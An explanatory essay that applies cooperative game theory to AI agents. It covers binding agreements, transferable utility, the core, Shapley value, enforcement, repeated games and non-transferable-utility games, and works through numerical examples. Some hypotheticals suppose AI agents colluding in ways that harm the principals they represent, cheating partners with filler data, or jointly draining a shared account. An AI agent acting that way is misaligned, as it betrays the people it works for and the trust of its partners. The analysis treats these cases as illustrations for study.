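# When cooperative game theory applies to AI agents: binding agreements, transferable utility and the worth of coalitions

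## What does cooperative game theory take for granted?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision makers affect one another's results. Non-cooperative game theory analyses individuals who each choose for themselves, while cooperative game theorists start with what every possible group could earn by acting together. From this they work out which groups are likely to form and how the members will, or should, divide the proceeds. Economists have used cooperative game theory to study markets, and political scientists have used it to study power in parliaments. It is also an obvious candidate for describing how AI agents might team up, but it applies only to the extent that its assumptions hold for them.

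Both branches use the same basic terms. A player is anyone or anything that makes choices in the game. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a player's move in every situation where that player might have to act. The players' strategies together determine the outcome and each player's payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium point, now usually called a Nash equilibrium, as a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. He proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, provided that players may choose their moves at random.

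Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not carry out. Suppose that A and B can earn 60 together, and that A makes B a take-it-or-leave-it offer. B plans to refuse anything under 50, and A, knowing this, offers 50. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if A did offer 20, B would do better to accept it than to refuse and get nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans because it requires that no player could gain by changing plans alone at any point in the game, including points the players never reach. In this example, B would accept any positive offer, and A would keep almost everything.

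### Two ways of modelling an agreement

Now suppose that A and B agree to split the 60 equally, and that the client will pay the whole sum into A's account. In a non-cooperative model, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that A will pass on B's 30 only if A still wants to once the money arrives. In a cooperative model, the analyst assumes that A and B can earn 60 together and divide it as they agree, without asking whether A will pay.

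*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) distinguishes cooperative from non-cooperative models by how much detail they leave out. The fullest description of a game is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that moment. Removing the timing and information leaves a list of strategies and payoffs, and removing the strategies as well leaves only what each group can achieve. Non-cooperative models can capture how the details of an interaction shape its outcome, so their predictions may change with small changes in those details. Cooperative models avoid that sensitivity, but they mostly assume that a group has formed and that certain payoffs are open to it.

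Cooperative games are usually distinguished from non-cooperative ones by whether the players can make enforceable agreements. The names are misleading, because players in either kind of game may be selfish or eager to cooperate. Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2003), in *Values for strategic games in which players cooperate*, prefer an account by van Damme and Furth, in which the two kinds of model differ in their level of detail. A non-cooperative model includes every opportunity to cooperate as a formal move, while a cooperative model is incomplete and leaves the players free to act outside the listed rules. This is probably the better description of what modellers do. But the usual distinction is more useful for deciding whether to apply the theory to a particular set of AI agents, because one can check whether those agents can make enforceable agreements.

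The central object of cooperative game theory is the characteristic function, written v. It assigns to every coalition S a number v(S), called its worth, which is the total that S can secure for its members. A coalition is any group of players that can coordinate their actions by agreement, and the coalition of all players is the grand coalition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the characteristic function in the field's founding book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), first for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss (chapter 6), and then for games in general (chapter 11). They derived v(S) from an underlying game of strategy. Carpente and colleagues describe the procedure as treating S as a single player facing a single opponent, made up of everyone else, who tries to keep the payoff of S as low as possible. The worth of S is the payoff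 it can expect against that opponent.

### Three separate assumptions

Writing down a number v(S) and asking how to divide it commits the analyst to three things.

The members of coalition S must be able to rely on one another, so their agreements must be binding, meaning that something other than their own later choices makes them keep their word. Nash described cooperative games as those in which the players can communicate and form coalitions "enforced by an umpire". The mathematics does not specify what could act as the umpire, which is a practical question.

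Utility must be transferable, meaning that one player can give up a unit of payoff and another can gain exactly one unit. Otherwise, a single total would not describe what a coalition can do for its members. Von Neumann and Morgenstern ensured this by assuming that everyone in the economy wants money, that money is freely transferable, and that it is identical to whatever satisfaction each participant desires. They called their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic" because they wanted to move on to another problem.

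The theory also assumes that each coalition has a definite worth, whatever the players outside it do. Serrano notes that this assumption is implicit in the standard formulation, where outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from reaching any of the payoffs listed for it. The basic model leaves out externalities, the effects of one group's actions on the payoffs of others.

These assumptions are independent. Games with non-transferable utility (NTU games) assume enforcement but not transferability. In an NTU game, a coalition has a set V(S) of possible payoff combinations instead of a single number. If A and B can commit to a joint job but cannot pay each other, and the job leaves 45 with A and 15 with B, they can achieve that combination but cannot split the total evenly. Transferable utility (TU) is the special case in which V(S) contains every combination that adds up to v(S) or less. Nash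 thought it "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume any transferability, because if players can pay each other, the modeller can include the payments as moves in the game. Aumann, who did much of the later work on NTU games, held that many economic situations are more naturally NTU than TU.

The other assumptions can also fail on their own. Two strangers with cash can pay each other on the spot even if they can't enforce a promise, so they have transferable utility without binding agreements. A and B may have an enforceable contract and a common currency, while the 60 they expect falls to 40 because C has started competing with them.

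### Three agents with 120 to divide

A small example illustrates the main solution concepts. Three AI agents, A, B and C, can take on paid work. None can earn anything alone, but any two can do a job that pays 60, and all three together can do one that pays 120. In symbols, v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0, v(AB) = v(AC) = v(BC) = 60 and v(ABC) = 120. For now, all the assumptions hold: the agents keep every agreement they sign, they can transfer money freely among themselves and care only about money, and any pair can earn its 60 no matter what the third agent does.

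The core is the set of divisions of the total that no coalition can improve on by acting alone. Serrano traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881 and its game-theoretic form to Donald Gillies in 1959. In this example, the three payments x_A, x_B and x_C add up to 120. A and B have no reason to leave as long as x_A + x_B is at least 60. Since they receive 120 − x_C together, this means x_C ≤ 60. The same reasoning for the other two pairs gives x_A ≤ 60 and x_B ≤ 60. These limits also ensure that nobody receives less than 0, the worth of a lone agent, because if two agents receive at most 60 each, at least 0 remains for the third. The core therefore consists of every division of the 120 that gives nobody more than 60.

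That leaves a wide range of possible divisions. The equal division (40, 40, 40) is in the core, and so is (60, 60, 0), in which C works for nothing. C cannot do better by teaming up with A, because A would want more than 60 to leave and the two of them could earn only 60 together. The division (70, 25, 25) is outside the core, because B and C get 50 between them and could earn 60 without A.

Lloyd Shapley wanted a single answer, and in 1953 he found one. Let the agents join one at a time, credit each with what its arrival adds to the total, and average over all possible orders of arrival. In the example the first agent to arrive adds 0, the second adds 60, and the third raises the total from 60 to 120 and so adds 60 as well. There are six orders, and each agent comes first in two of them, second in two and third in two. Its average contribution is (2 × 0 + 2 × 60 + 2 × 60) / 6 = 40, so the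 Shapley value is (40, 40, 40). With n players the general formula for player i is

Shᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which i arrives to find exactly the other members of S already there.

Shapley began with four conditions on a fair rule. The rule should pay out the whole of v(N), the worth of the grand coalition. It should pay two players equally if they contribute the same to every coalition, and pay nothing to a player who never contributes anything. When two games are added together, it should pay each player the sum of what it pays them in the two games separately. Shapley then proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions, which is to pay each player the average of their marginal contributions. In the three-agent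 example, the agents are interchangeable, so equal treatment gives each of them 40 without any averaging. Serrano uses the core to illustrate prediction and the Shapley value to illustrate recommendation, while granting that this is a simplification.

One of the two can hold without the other, as changing one number in the example shows. Suppose each pair earns an amount a instead of 60, a general case that the economist Debraj Ray works out in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*. A division in the core must give every pair at least a. Adding the conditions for the three pairs counts each agent twice, so 2 × 120 ≥ 3a, and a can be at most 80. When a is exactly 80, the core contains only the division (40, 40, 40), and when a is higher, the core is empty.

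If a = 90, all three players together still earn more than any pair, 120 against 90, but a pair earns 45 a head and the full group only 40. If someone proposes 40 each, A and B can do better as a pair, with 45 each. C, left with nothing, can then offer A 50 and keep 40. That leaves B with nothing, so B can offer C 45 and keep 45, and so on without end. Ray shows that in every TU game where a coalition's worth depends only on its size, the core is non-empty exactly when no smaller coalition earns more per head than the grand coalition.

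Olga Bondareva and Shapley found the corresponding condition for TU games in general in the 1960s. Serrano interprets it as a kind of time-sharing. If each agent spends half its time in each of its two pairs, the three pairs each operate half the time and together produce 3a/2. If any timetable of this kind produces more than the grand coalition, no division of the grand coalition's earnings can keep every group content; otherwise, the core is non-empty.

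When a = 90, the Shapley value is still 40 for each agent, because the first, second and third to arrive add 0, 90 and 30. This division satisfies all of Shapley's conditions, but any two agents would reject it because it gives them 80 together and they could have 90. The empty core reflects instability in the negotiation, before anyone has signed, rather than a failure of enforcement. Once A and B have signed a binding agreement, A cannot accept a better offer from C.

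### Who is the player?

So far A, B and C have been players in their own right, but if they are AI agents, the modeller has to defend that choice. An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. It normally acts for a person or organization, called the principal. There may also be an operator, a company that runs the system and can change its instructions or shut it down. A textbook player chooses the strategy, receives the payoff and answers for a broken agreement. A merchant trading on her own account does all three. With a purchasing agent, the software chooses the strategy, the retailer that deployed it collects the 40, and either the retailer or the operator may have to answer for a broken agreement.

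Who counts as a player changes the results, even when the software and the jobs stay the same. Suppose that A and B both work for one firm, while C works for someone else. If the agents are the players, the Shapley value gives the firm 40 + 40 = 80 and C's principal 40. If the two principals are the players, the firm can earn 60 by itself, using A and B, C's principal can earn nothing alone, and together they can earn 120. The firm adds 60 if it joins first and 120 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 90, and C's principal gets 30.

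The effect on the core can be even larger. In the version where a pair earns 90, the core is empty when the three agents are independent. With two principals, the core contains every division that gives the firm at least 90 and C's principal at least 0, because C can no longer lure A away from B.

The right number of players depends on who controls the choices. If the firm directs A and B as a unit, they are one player, even if they run as separate programs. If it gives them separate budgets and targets and lets each make its own deals, treating them as two may be more accurate. An agent may also pursue goals its principal doesn't share. A coalition could then benefit the agents that form it but harm the people they represent, and a calculation based on the agents' payoffs would not reveal the harm. If a single operator runs all three agents and can instruct them as it likes, it has a scheduling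 problem rather than a coalition problem.

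## What makes an agreement binding?

After identifying the players, the analyst needs to check whether they can rely on one another's promises. Game theorists did not at first treat this as a separate question. In 1928 von Neumann argued that each player must choose a strategy independently of the others, because a strategy already includes a response to everything the player might observe. Yet for games with more than two players he assumed that coalitions choose their strategies jointly. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, considers the two assumptions inconsistent. If players choose independently, a coalition needs some way to hold its members to the joint plan.

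In 1951 Nash distinguished cooperative games, which have an umpire to enforce agreements, from non-cooperative games, in which everyone acts "without collaboration or communication". John Harsanyi kept enforcement as the dividing line but dropped the ban on communication. He thought the ban needlessly restrictive, because talk without enforcement would not help the players to cooperate (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, 1994). He also counted irrevocable threats as part of a cooperative game. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, B's plan to refuse anything under 50 was an empty threat, but if B could commit to it, A would have to offer 50.

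Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, make the same distinction and give courts as an example of an enforcer. Without an enforcer, they write, only equilibrium agreements can last. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, allows more sources of enforcement. An agreement may be binding because of the law, social sanctions or the parties' future dealings, and cooperative theorists assume that one of these works. That assumption is reasonable for firms in a country with good courts, but anyone applying the theory to AI agents has to check it.

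### A Prisoner's Dilemma with and without an enforcer

The 60 that A and B can earn together might come from an exchange. Each spends 25 on computing to prepare a dataset that is worth 55 to the other. If both keep their word, each ends up with 55 − 25 = 30. But either agent could save the 25 by sending filler, which costs nothing to make and is worthless to the recipient.

| | B sends real data | B sends filler |
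|---|---|---|
| **A sends real data** | A gets 30, B gets 30 | A gets −25, B gets 55 |
| **A sends filler** | A gets 55, B gets −25 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A and B each earn 25 more by sending filler, whatever the other does, so both send filler and earn nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting although both would earn more if they cooperated. Holt and Roth trace it to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard there and made up the story about two prisoners. In that experiment and many later ones, people often cooperated to some degree, so the equilibrium is not always a good prediction of behaviour.

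A cooperative model of the exchange would contain only the values v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 60, so it would leave out the temptation to cheat.

To replace the assumption of binding agreements with a condition, suppose that an enforcer catches a cheat with probability q and then imposes a penalty p. An agent that gains g by breaking a promise, and cares only about its expected payoff, will keep the promise if

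q × p ≥ g.

Here the gain from cheating, g, is 25. If the chance of being caught, q, is 0.5, a penalty of 40 costs a cheat 20 on average, so cheating is still profitable. A deposit of 60, which the agent forfeits if caught, costs a cheat 30 on average. When B sends real data, A gets 30 by sending real data too and an average of 55 − 30 = 25 by cheating. When B cheats, A gets −25 by sending real data and an average of −30 by cheating. Each agent therefore does best by keeping its word whatever the other does, provided the forfeited money goes to neither of them.

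A deposit is also easier to collect than a fine. If A has only 40 in its account, a fine of 60 can collect only 40, which is too little. But A and B must tie up 120 between them to protect an exchange that earns them 60.

The enforcer may also punish honest agents by mistake. If this happens with probability f, an honest agent loses f × p on average, and the condition becomes (q − f) × p ≥ g. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the deposit must be at least 62.5, so 60 is no longer enough.

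### Every breach, every member, every coalition

Cooperative theory needs the expected penalty to be at least as large as the gain for each possible breach by each member. A could send filler, deliver late or sell a copy of B's data to C, and the enforcer may detect some of these breaches more reliably than others.

The condition also has to hold in every coalition that might form. Ten agents can form 1,013 different coalitions of two or more. Coalitions that never form still matter, because the threat to form them affects how the agents divide the money.

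Suppose that, in the example of three agents dividing 120, the enforcer covers contracts between A and B and contracts among all three, but not contracts between C and just one other agent. If those pairs cannot cooperate without enforcement, v(AC) and v(BC) fall from 60 to 0, while v(AB) stays at 60 and v(ABC) at 120. C now adds 60 if it arrives last and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value falls from 40 to 20, and A and B get 50 each. The core now includes (110, 10, 0), which B and C would previously have rejected because they could earn 60 together. The grand coalition's agreement is as secure as before, but C is worse off because it can no longer make a credible deal with just one partner.

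### From breach to penalty

The expected penalty depends on whether B notices the breach and can prove it to the enforcer. Poor results may not be enough for B to identify a breach, because A may have sent bad data or B may have used good data badly. The enforcer did not see the work and may not be able to judge it. If B notices 80% of breaches and can prove 62.5% of those, q is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

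After that, the enforcer has to punish the offender. If it collects only four in five penalties, a penalty of 60 costs a cheat 24 on average and no longer deters cheating. A program that holds the deposit can collect penalties automatically, but it still needs a reliable way to tell real data from filler.

The enforcer also needs a reason to act. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* models enforcers as players in a repeated game. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if punishment costs producers enough relative to the cost of cooperating, and if conflict costs enforcers more than twice as much as either staying informed or punishing their clients. The game must also be likely enough to continue, and punishments must last long enough. But there is always an equilibrium in which enforcers never punish and nobody cooperates. An agreement that is binding for A and B may therefore depend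 on a self-enforcing arrangement among the people or systems that enforce it.

Even a reliable enforcer may not help if the parties can renegotiate after a breach. Suppose B can always prove that A sent filler, and if B reports it, A loses its deposit of 60 to a third party. B gains nothing by reporting, so A can offer B 10 to keep quiet. Both are then better off than if B reports, and A ends up with 55 − 10 = 45, more than the 30 it would have earned honestly. Paying the forfeited deposit to B would solve this, because B would then want at least 60 to stay quiet, but it would also give B a reason to accuse an honest partner.

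However, it is sometimes better to let the parties cancel an agreement. Suppose that, in the version of the three-agent game where a pair earns 90, A and B have signed a contract that gives them 45 each. C then proposes that all three work together for 120, with 50 each for A and B and 20 for C. Everyone gains if A and B cancel their contract and accept. Ray therefore analyses reversible and irreversible agreements separately. An analyst who calls an agreement binding should say whether one party can leave, whether all the parties together can cancel it, or whether neither is possible.

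### Incomplete contracts

Some promises cannot be enforced because the contract is incomplete. An incomplete contract doesn't say what the parties must do in some circumstances, or relies on terms that the enforcer cannot check. Suppose the enforcer can count the records in a dataset but cannot judge their accuracy. If the contract requires 10,000 records, A can comply by delivering 10,000 carelessly made ones. For this kind of cheating q is zero, so no penalty can prevent it.

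This reduces the coalition's worth. If a careless dataset costs 5 to make and is worth 15 to the recipient, A and B can count on only 10 each from a contract that specifies the number of records. Unless something else makes them do careful work, v(AB) is 20 rather than 60. An analyst who counts everything the agents could do together, rather than only what they can commit to, will overstate the worth of coalitions.

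Gaps in a contract also cause trouble when circumstances change. Suppose B has spent 25 on data that only A can use, and A's client then asks for a different format. If the contract doesn't specify who pays for the conversion, A can insist that B does, knowing that B can't sell the data to anyone else. If B expects this, it may not start the work.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

Repeated dealings can sometimes replace an enforcer. Suppose A and B make the same exchange every month with no fixed end date. Under a trigger strategy, each sends real data until either of them sends filler, after which both send filler permanently. The discount factor, δ, is the weight an agent puts on a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if the agent is impatient or the relationship is likely to end soon.

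An agent that always cooperates gets 30 + 30δ + 30δ² + …, which adds up to 30 / (1 − δ). An agent that cheats gets 55 this month and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if 30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 55, or δ ≥ 25/55, about 0.45. For any Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where T is the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner, R is the payoff when both cooperate and P is the payoff when both cheat. Carrying out the threat is also in each agent's interest, because once B sends only filler, A cannot gain by sending real data. The agreement is thus a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

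Future losses replace the penalty here, and B only has to notice the breach, not prove it to anyone else. This helps where the recipient can easily recognize quality but can't easily demonstrate it to a court. If B notices 80% of breaches, the gain of 25 must not exceed 0.8 × 30δ / (1 − δ), so δ must be at least 25/49, or about 0.51. But the arrangement depends on B knowing whom it is dealing with. If A's principal can replace A with a new agent under another name, B may not know whom to stop trusting.

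A fixed end date also undermines the agreement. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Dresher and Flood had two people play 100 rounds, and the players cooperated in some rounds and defected in others. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Nash replied that a pair of trigger strategies is nearly an equilibrium in a 100-round game and exactly an equilibrium in an endless one. He doubted that players could reason all the way back from round 100.

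Even when the discount factor is high enough, cheating every month remains an equilibrium. This weakens Harsanyi's case for ignoring communication, because talking might help the players settle on the better equilibrium. Myerson recalls Thomas Schelling's point that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to play it. But *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* describes Aumann's argument that promises carry no information about the players' intentions when each player wants the other to choose a particular strategy whatever it plans to do itself. A wants real data from B whether or not it plans to cheat, so it would promise to cooperate in either case.

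### When groups break agreements

Repetition is less effective at deterring groups than individuals from breaking an agreement. Suppose all three agents do the job that pays 120 every month, and the money goes into a shared account. At the end of the month the account pays each agent 40, unless two of the three sign for an earlier withdrawal. No agent can gain by breaking the agreement alone, so leaving the money in place is a Nash equilibrium. But A and B can sign together and take 60 each.

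If C then refuses to work with them, A and B can still earn 60 a month as a pair, or 30 each. Each gains 20 once from the theft and loses 10 a month afterwards, so the loss deters them only if 10δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 20, which means δ ≥ 2/3. If one agent could steal 20 by itself and the others expelled it, it would lose 40 a month, and a discount factor of 1/3 would be enough to deter it. The pair is harder to deter because its members can still work together.

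Groups can also call off a punishment. After A cheats B in the monthly exchange, both get nothing under the trigger strategies, but each would get 30 a month if B forgave the breach. If A expects B to forgive, the threat of punishment does not deter A from cheating.

In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (1987), Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston studied players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. They argued that a self-enforcing agreement must be a Nash equilibrium, but that this is not enough, because a group may be able to arrange a deviation that benefits all its members. Aumann had proposed a stricter test, strong equilibrium, in 1959. It requires that no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together.

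Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain why this test is too strict: it rejects an agreement even if the agents who would deviate from it together wouldn't follow through. In the one-shot data exchange, both agents sending filler is not a strong equilibrium, because they would gain by switching to real data together. Yet if they agreed to switch, each would break the agreement and send filler anyway. Both sending real data isn't a strong equilibrium either, because each agent would gain by cheating alone, and the game has no other strong equilibrium.

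A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand self-enforcing deviations. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the deviating coalition could gain from a further self-enforcing deviation. Both agents sending filler is stable by this test, but the agreement about the shared account is not, because once A and B plan to take 60 each, neither gains by backing out alone. C might break up that plan by offering A 70 to sign with C instead, but the definition does not cover such offers.

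## When can utility pass from one player to another?

Even if an enforcer guarantees every agreement, a single number v(S) can misdescribe what a coalition can do for its members, because their total utility may depend on how they divide it.

On a graph with agent A's payoff on one axis and agent B's on the other, the Pareto frontier is the set of achievable points at which neither agent can gain unless the other loses. Utility is transferable if every two-member coalition's frontier is a straight line with slope −1, so that one member can gain whatever the other gives up. For larger coalitions, the frontier must be a flat surface on which the payoffs always add up to the same total. *Transferable utility and demand functions* (Chiappori and Gugl, 2020) stresses that this is a property of preferences rather than of a particular utility scale. Many scales can represent the same preferences,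 and utility is transferable if at least one choice of scales produces these frontiers in every situation the model covers.

### Utility that is linear in money

Modellers usually obtain transferable utility by assuming that player i's utility has the form

Uᵢ(x, ξ) = uᵢ(x) + ξ,

where ξ is the money that the player gains or loses and x describes everything else, such as who does which job. Each credit adds one unit of utility, whatever x is and however rich the player already is. The formula also implies that a player who would pay 30 for a dataset when poor would pay exactly 30 when rich.

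The players must also be allowed to pay each other. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, treat this as a separate assumption and illustrate it with three voters, A, B and C, who choose between two options by majority. The first option is worth 10 each to A and B and nothing to C, and the second is worth 15 to C and nothing to the others. All three have utility linear in money. If the rules forbid buying votes, A and B choose the first option and the outcome (10, 10, 0) is in the core.

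If the rules allow payments, C can offer A 12 to vote for the second option. B can win A back by paying A 3 of its own 10, which leaves A with 13 and B with 7. C can then offer B 8, and so on. A and B can earn 20 together, either of them can earn 15 with C, and all three can earn only 20, so the core is empty. Allowing payments removes the stable outcome, even though the players' preferences are the same in both versions.

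The players must also have enough money. Suppose that in the original three-agent game, where any pair earns 60 and all three earn 120, the client pays A after the work is finished. B and C want to be paid in advance, but A has only 50 and cannot borrow. A can therefore pay them a total of at most 50, and they would do better to work as a pair and earn 60. The frontier still has a slope of −1, but it ends where A's money runs out. Kaneko and Wooders warn that this limit may matter most in large games, where some divisions require a few players to receive very large transfers from everyone else.

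### What the players must have in common

Players often care about what money can buy rather than about money itself. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found the condition under which transferable utility survives in an exchange economy. Apart from some technical requirements, utility is transferable if and only if the satisfaction that player i can buy with income mᵢ at prices p has the form

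vᵢ(p, mᵢ) = α(p) mᵢ + βᵢ(p).

This is the Gorman polar form. The term βᵢ can differ between players, so they need not have identical tastes. But α has no subscript, so at any given prices an extra credit must add the same amount to everyone's utility, rich or poor, and all the players would spend the extra credit in the same way.

Suppose A spends all its money on computing, B spends all its money on storage, and each agent's utility is the number of units it buys. When both goods cost one credit per unit, B can gain one unit of utility for each unit A gives up. If the price of computing doubles, A saves two credits by giving up one unit, and B can use them to buy two. The frontier is still straight, but its slope is now −2. Rescaling A's utility could restore the one-for-one trade at the new price, but no single scale works at both prices. Chiappori and Gugl extend the condition to groups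 that share some goods, as a household does, and conclude that the main drawback of assuming transferable utility is that it limits how much the members can differ.

Utility can be transferable even if the players' welfare can't be compared. If B has a report that it would pay 20 for, and A would pay 30, then A can buy it for 25 and both are better off, so the pair's worth is higher when A has the report. We can work this out without knowing whose welfare would increase more. Kaneko and Wooders therefore interpret v(S) as a description of the payoffs available to a coalition, and they point out that the core doesn't require comparing welfare either.

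Claiming that a division is fair involves comparing utility between players. Paying three agents 40 credits each treats their principals equally in money, but 40 credits may matter far more to a poor principal than to a rich one. The formula for transferable utility assumes there are no such differences. As Kaneko and Wooders remark, income effects are central to questions about fair distribution, so a model without them is a poor basis for answering those questions.

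### Square roots and risk

Suppose that A and B divide 100 credits and that each agent's utility is the square root of its share. If A takes everything, its utility is 10 and B's is 0, for a total of 10. If they take 50 each, each agent's utility is about 7.07, for a total of about 14.1. The frontier is a quarter of a circle with a radius of 10. Total utility depends on how they divide the credits, so no single number gives the total they can share.

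Squaring each agent's utility fixes this by converting it back into credits, which makes the frontier a straight line again. Squaring also preserves each agent's ranking of guaranteed amounts, since an agent that prefers 60 credits to 50 does so on either scale.

But the repair fails if the agents also have to evaluate risks. Suppose they toss a coin for the whole 100. Each then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is the utility of 25 credits for certain. On the squared scale, the coin toss has an average value of 50, the same as an even split, so an analyst using that scale would conclude that A and B are indifferent between the two, although both would much prefer the even split. Changing the zero point or unit of a utility scale doesn't affect how expected utilities rank the options, but squaring the scale changes the attitude to risk that it represents.

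Kaneko and Wooders show that under uncertainty, transferable utility also requires players to be risk-neutral about money, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payout. This matters even if the jobs themselves carry no risk, because von Neumann and Morgenstern let coalitions choose strategies at random when they derived v(S) from a game of strategy.

Risk neutrality is a better approximation when the stakes are small compared with what the players own. If an agent has 10,000 credits in reserve and its utility is the square root of its total wealth, it values the same chance of winning 100 at about 49.94 credits, almost exactly its average payoff. An agent with a budget of 100 credits for a task can therefore value a gamble very differently from an agent that draws on a large company's account, even if the two run the same software.

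### When players cannot pay each other

Sometimes no payment is possible or acceptable. *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (2021) gives the examples of dating, where most people would not accept money to date an undesirable partner, and college admissions, where colleges do not typically sell their places. An analyst then needs an NTU game. A coalition S blocks a proposed outcome if some payoff combination in V(S) gives every member more than the proposal does. The core is again the set of outcomes that no coalition can block.

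Suppose that clients pay A, B and C directly, in fixed shares, and that the agents cannot pass money on.

| Who does the job | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| A and C | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| B and C | 0 | 45 | 15 |
| All three | 70 | 40 | 10 |

The totals are the same as in the original example, 60 for each pair and 120 for all three. But B and C block the joint job, because as a pair they get 45 and 15 instead of 40 and 10. A cannot persuade either of them to leave the pair, since every job that includes A pays B at most 40 and C only 10. A gets nothing, and the agents earn 60 in total when they could have earned 120.

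If payments are allowed, A could give 10 of its 70 to B and 15 to C. The payoffs would then be (45, 50, 25), which is in the core because nobody gets more than 60. Chiappori and Gugl note that in matching markets with transferable utility and no frictions, an outcome is stable exactly when it maximizes the total gain. Without transfers, a stable outcome can waste half of the total gain, as in the example with fixed shares.

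However, fixed shares can also protect an agreement. Take the version of the game in which each pair earns 90 and all three earn 120, where the core was empty. Suppose A gets 60 and B gets 30 when they work as a pair, B gets 60 and C gets 30 in their pair, and C gets 60 and A gets 30 in theirs. The three-way job gives each agent 40. No pair can block it, because one member of the pair would get only 30 and the other cannot transfer anything to make up the loss.

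In 1967 Herbert Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core, under mild technical assumptions about V(S). His definition of "balanced" extends the time-sharing idea behind Bondareva and Shapley's condition. It uses sets of coalitions among which every player could divide exactly all of its time, such as the three pairs each working half the time. Suppose a list gives one payoff for each player, and every coalition in such a set could give its own members their payoffs on the list. The game is balanced if the grand coalition can always provide the whole list too.

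In the example with fixed shares of 60 and 30, each agent gets only 30 in one of its pairs, so the three pairs can all support a list of payoffs only if it gives nobody more than 30. The grand coalition can support any such list because it pays each agent 40. If the pairs can divide their 90 freely, they can all support a list of 45 each, but the grand coalition would need 135 to do the same and has only 120. The other sets of coalitions to check are those that split the agents into separate groups, and these pass as long as the three agents can still work separately.

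Unlike Bondareva and Shapley's condition, Scarf's is sufficient but not necessary, as Ray notes, so a game can fail it and still have a stable outcome. Billera and Bixby showed that a market with finitely many goods meets a condition of this kind, as does every smaller group of its traders, if the traders' utility functions are continuous and concave. Concave means roughly that extra goods never become more valuable as a trader gets more of them.

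### Dividing the gains without transfers

The Shapley value uses differences between coalitions' totals, which an NTU game doesn't have. In 1969 Shapley proposed a way around this, called the λ-transfer value. The analyst chooses a positive weight λᵢ for each player and gives each coalition the largest weighted total that it can reach:

v_λ(S) = max Σ λᵢ aᵢ, over all payoff combinations a in V(S).

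The analyst then pretends that players can transfer weighted utility, computes the ordinary Shapley value of this new game, and divides each player's amount by that player's weight. If the players can reach the resulting payoffs without the imaginary transfers, those payoffs are a λ-transfer value. If not, the analyst tries other weights. Shapley proved that some set of weights always works, but there may be more than one such set.

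Roth (1980) objected in *Values for Games without Sidepayments* that this value and an earlier one proposed by Harsanyi give highly counter-intuitive results in some games. For example, suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, and only one pair can work at a time. If A and B work together, they get 30 each. If C works with either of them, C gets 48 and its partner gets 12. The agents are risk-neutral and can draw lots to decide which pair works. A and B both prefer working together to anything C can offer, and they don't need C's permission, so one would expect the payoffs to be (30, 30, 0).

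With equal weights, every pair has a total of 60, and so do all three agents together. The agents are therefore interchangeable in the weighted game, and its Shapley value is 20 each. They can average 20 each without transfers if A and B get the job with probability 7/12 and each of the other pairs gets it with probability 5/24. So (20, 20, 20) is a λ-transfer value, although it requires A and B to give up a guaranteed 30 each. C does well because the calculation treats the 60 that A and C can earn together as money they could divide freely, when A can get only 12 of it. If C's partner got 1 instead of 12, and C got 59, the method would still give C 20.

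The debate continued under the title *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, with a comment by Aumann (1985), a reply by Roth (1986) and a rejoinder by Aumann (1986). One possible defence of the value is that A cannot be sure of working with B. If C approaches A first and A refuses, C may go to B, and B may accept for fear of being left out. A might then take 12 rather than risk getting nothing. This argument is more persuasive if C can offer 29 than if it can offer 1, but the λ-transfer value is the same in both cases. It also depends on who meets whom and in what order, which V(S) leaves out.

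Harsanyi's own solution is more sensitive to what each coalition can actually give its members. It builds each agent's payoff from dividends, and with equal weights every member of a coalition gets the same dividend. A and B get dividends of 30 each from their coalition. A and C get only 12 each, because A cannot get more than that with C, and the same is true of B and C. The dividends add up to 42 each for A and B and 24 for C, or 108 in total. That is 48 more than the three agents can earn together, so the solution subtracts 16 from each, leaving (26, 26, 8). If C's partner in each pair could get only 1 instead of 12, C would end up with less than 1.

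In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart computed Harsanyi's solution for the disputed examples and reported that the difficulties disappear. That is generous for a game like this one, because A and B could still refuse 26 and take 30. But the ordinary Shapley value had the same weakness when each pair could earn 90, so the weakness is not specific to the NTU version.

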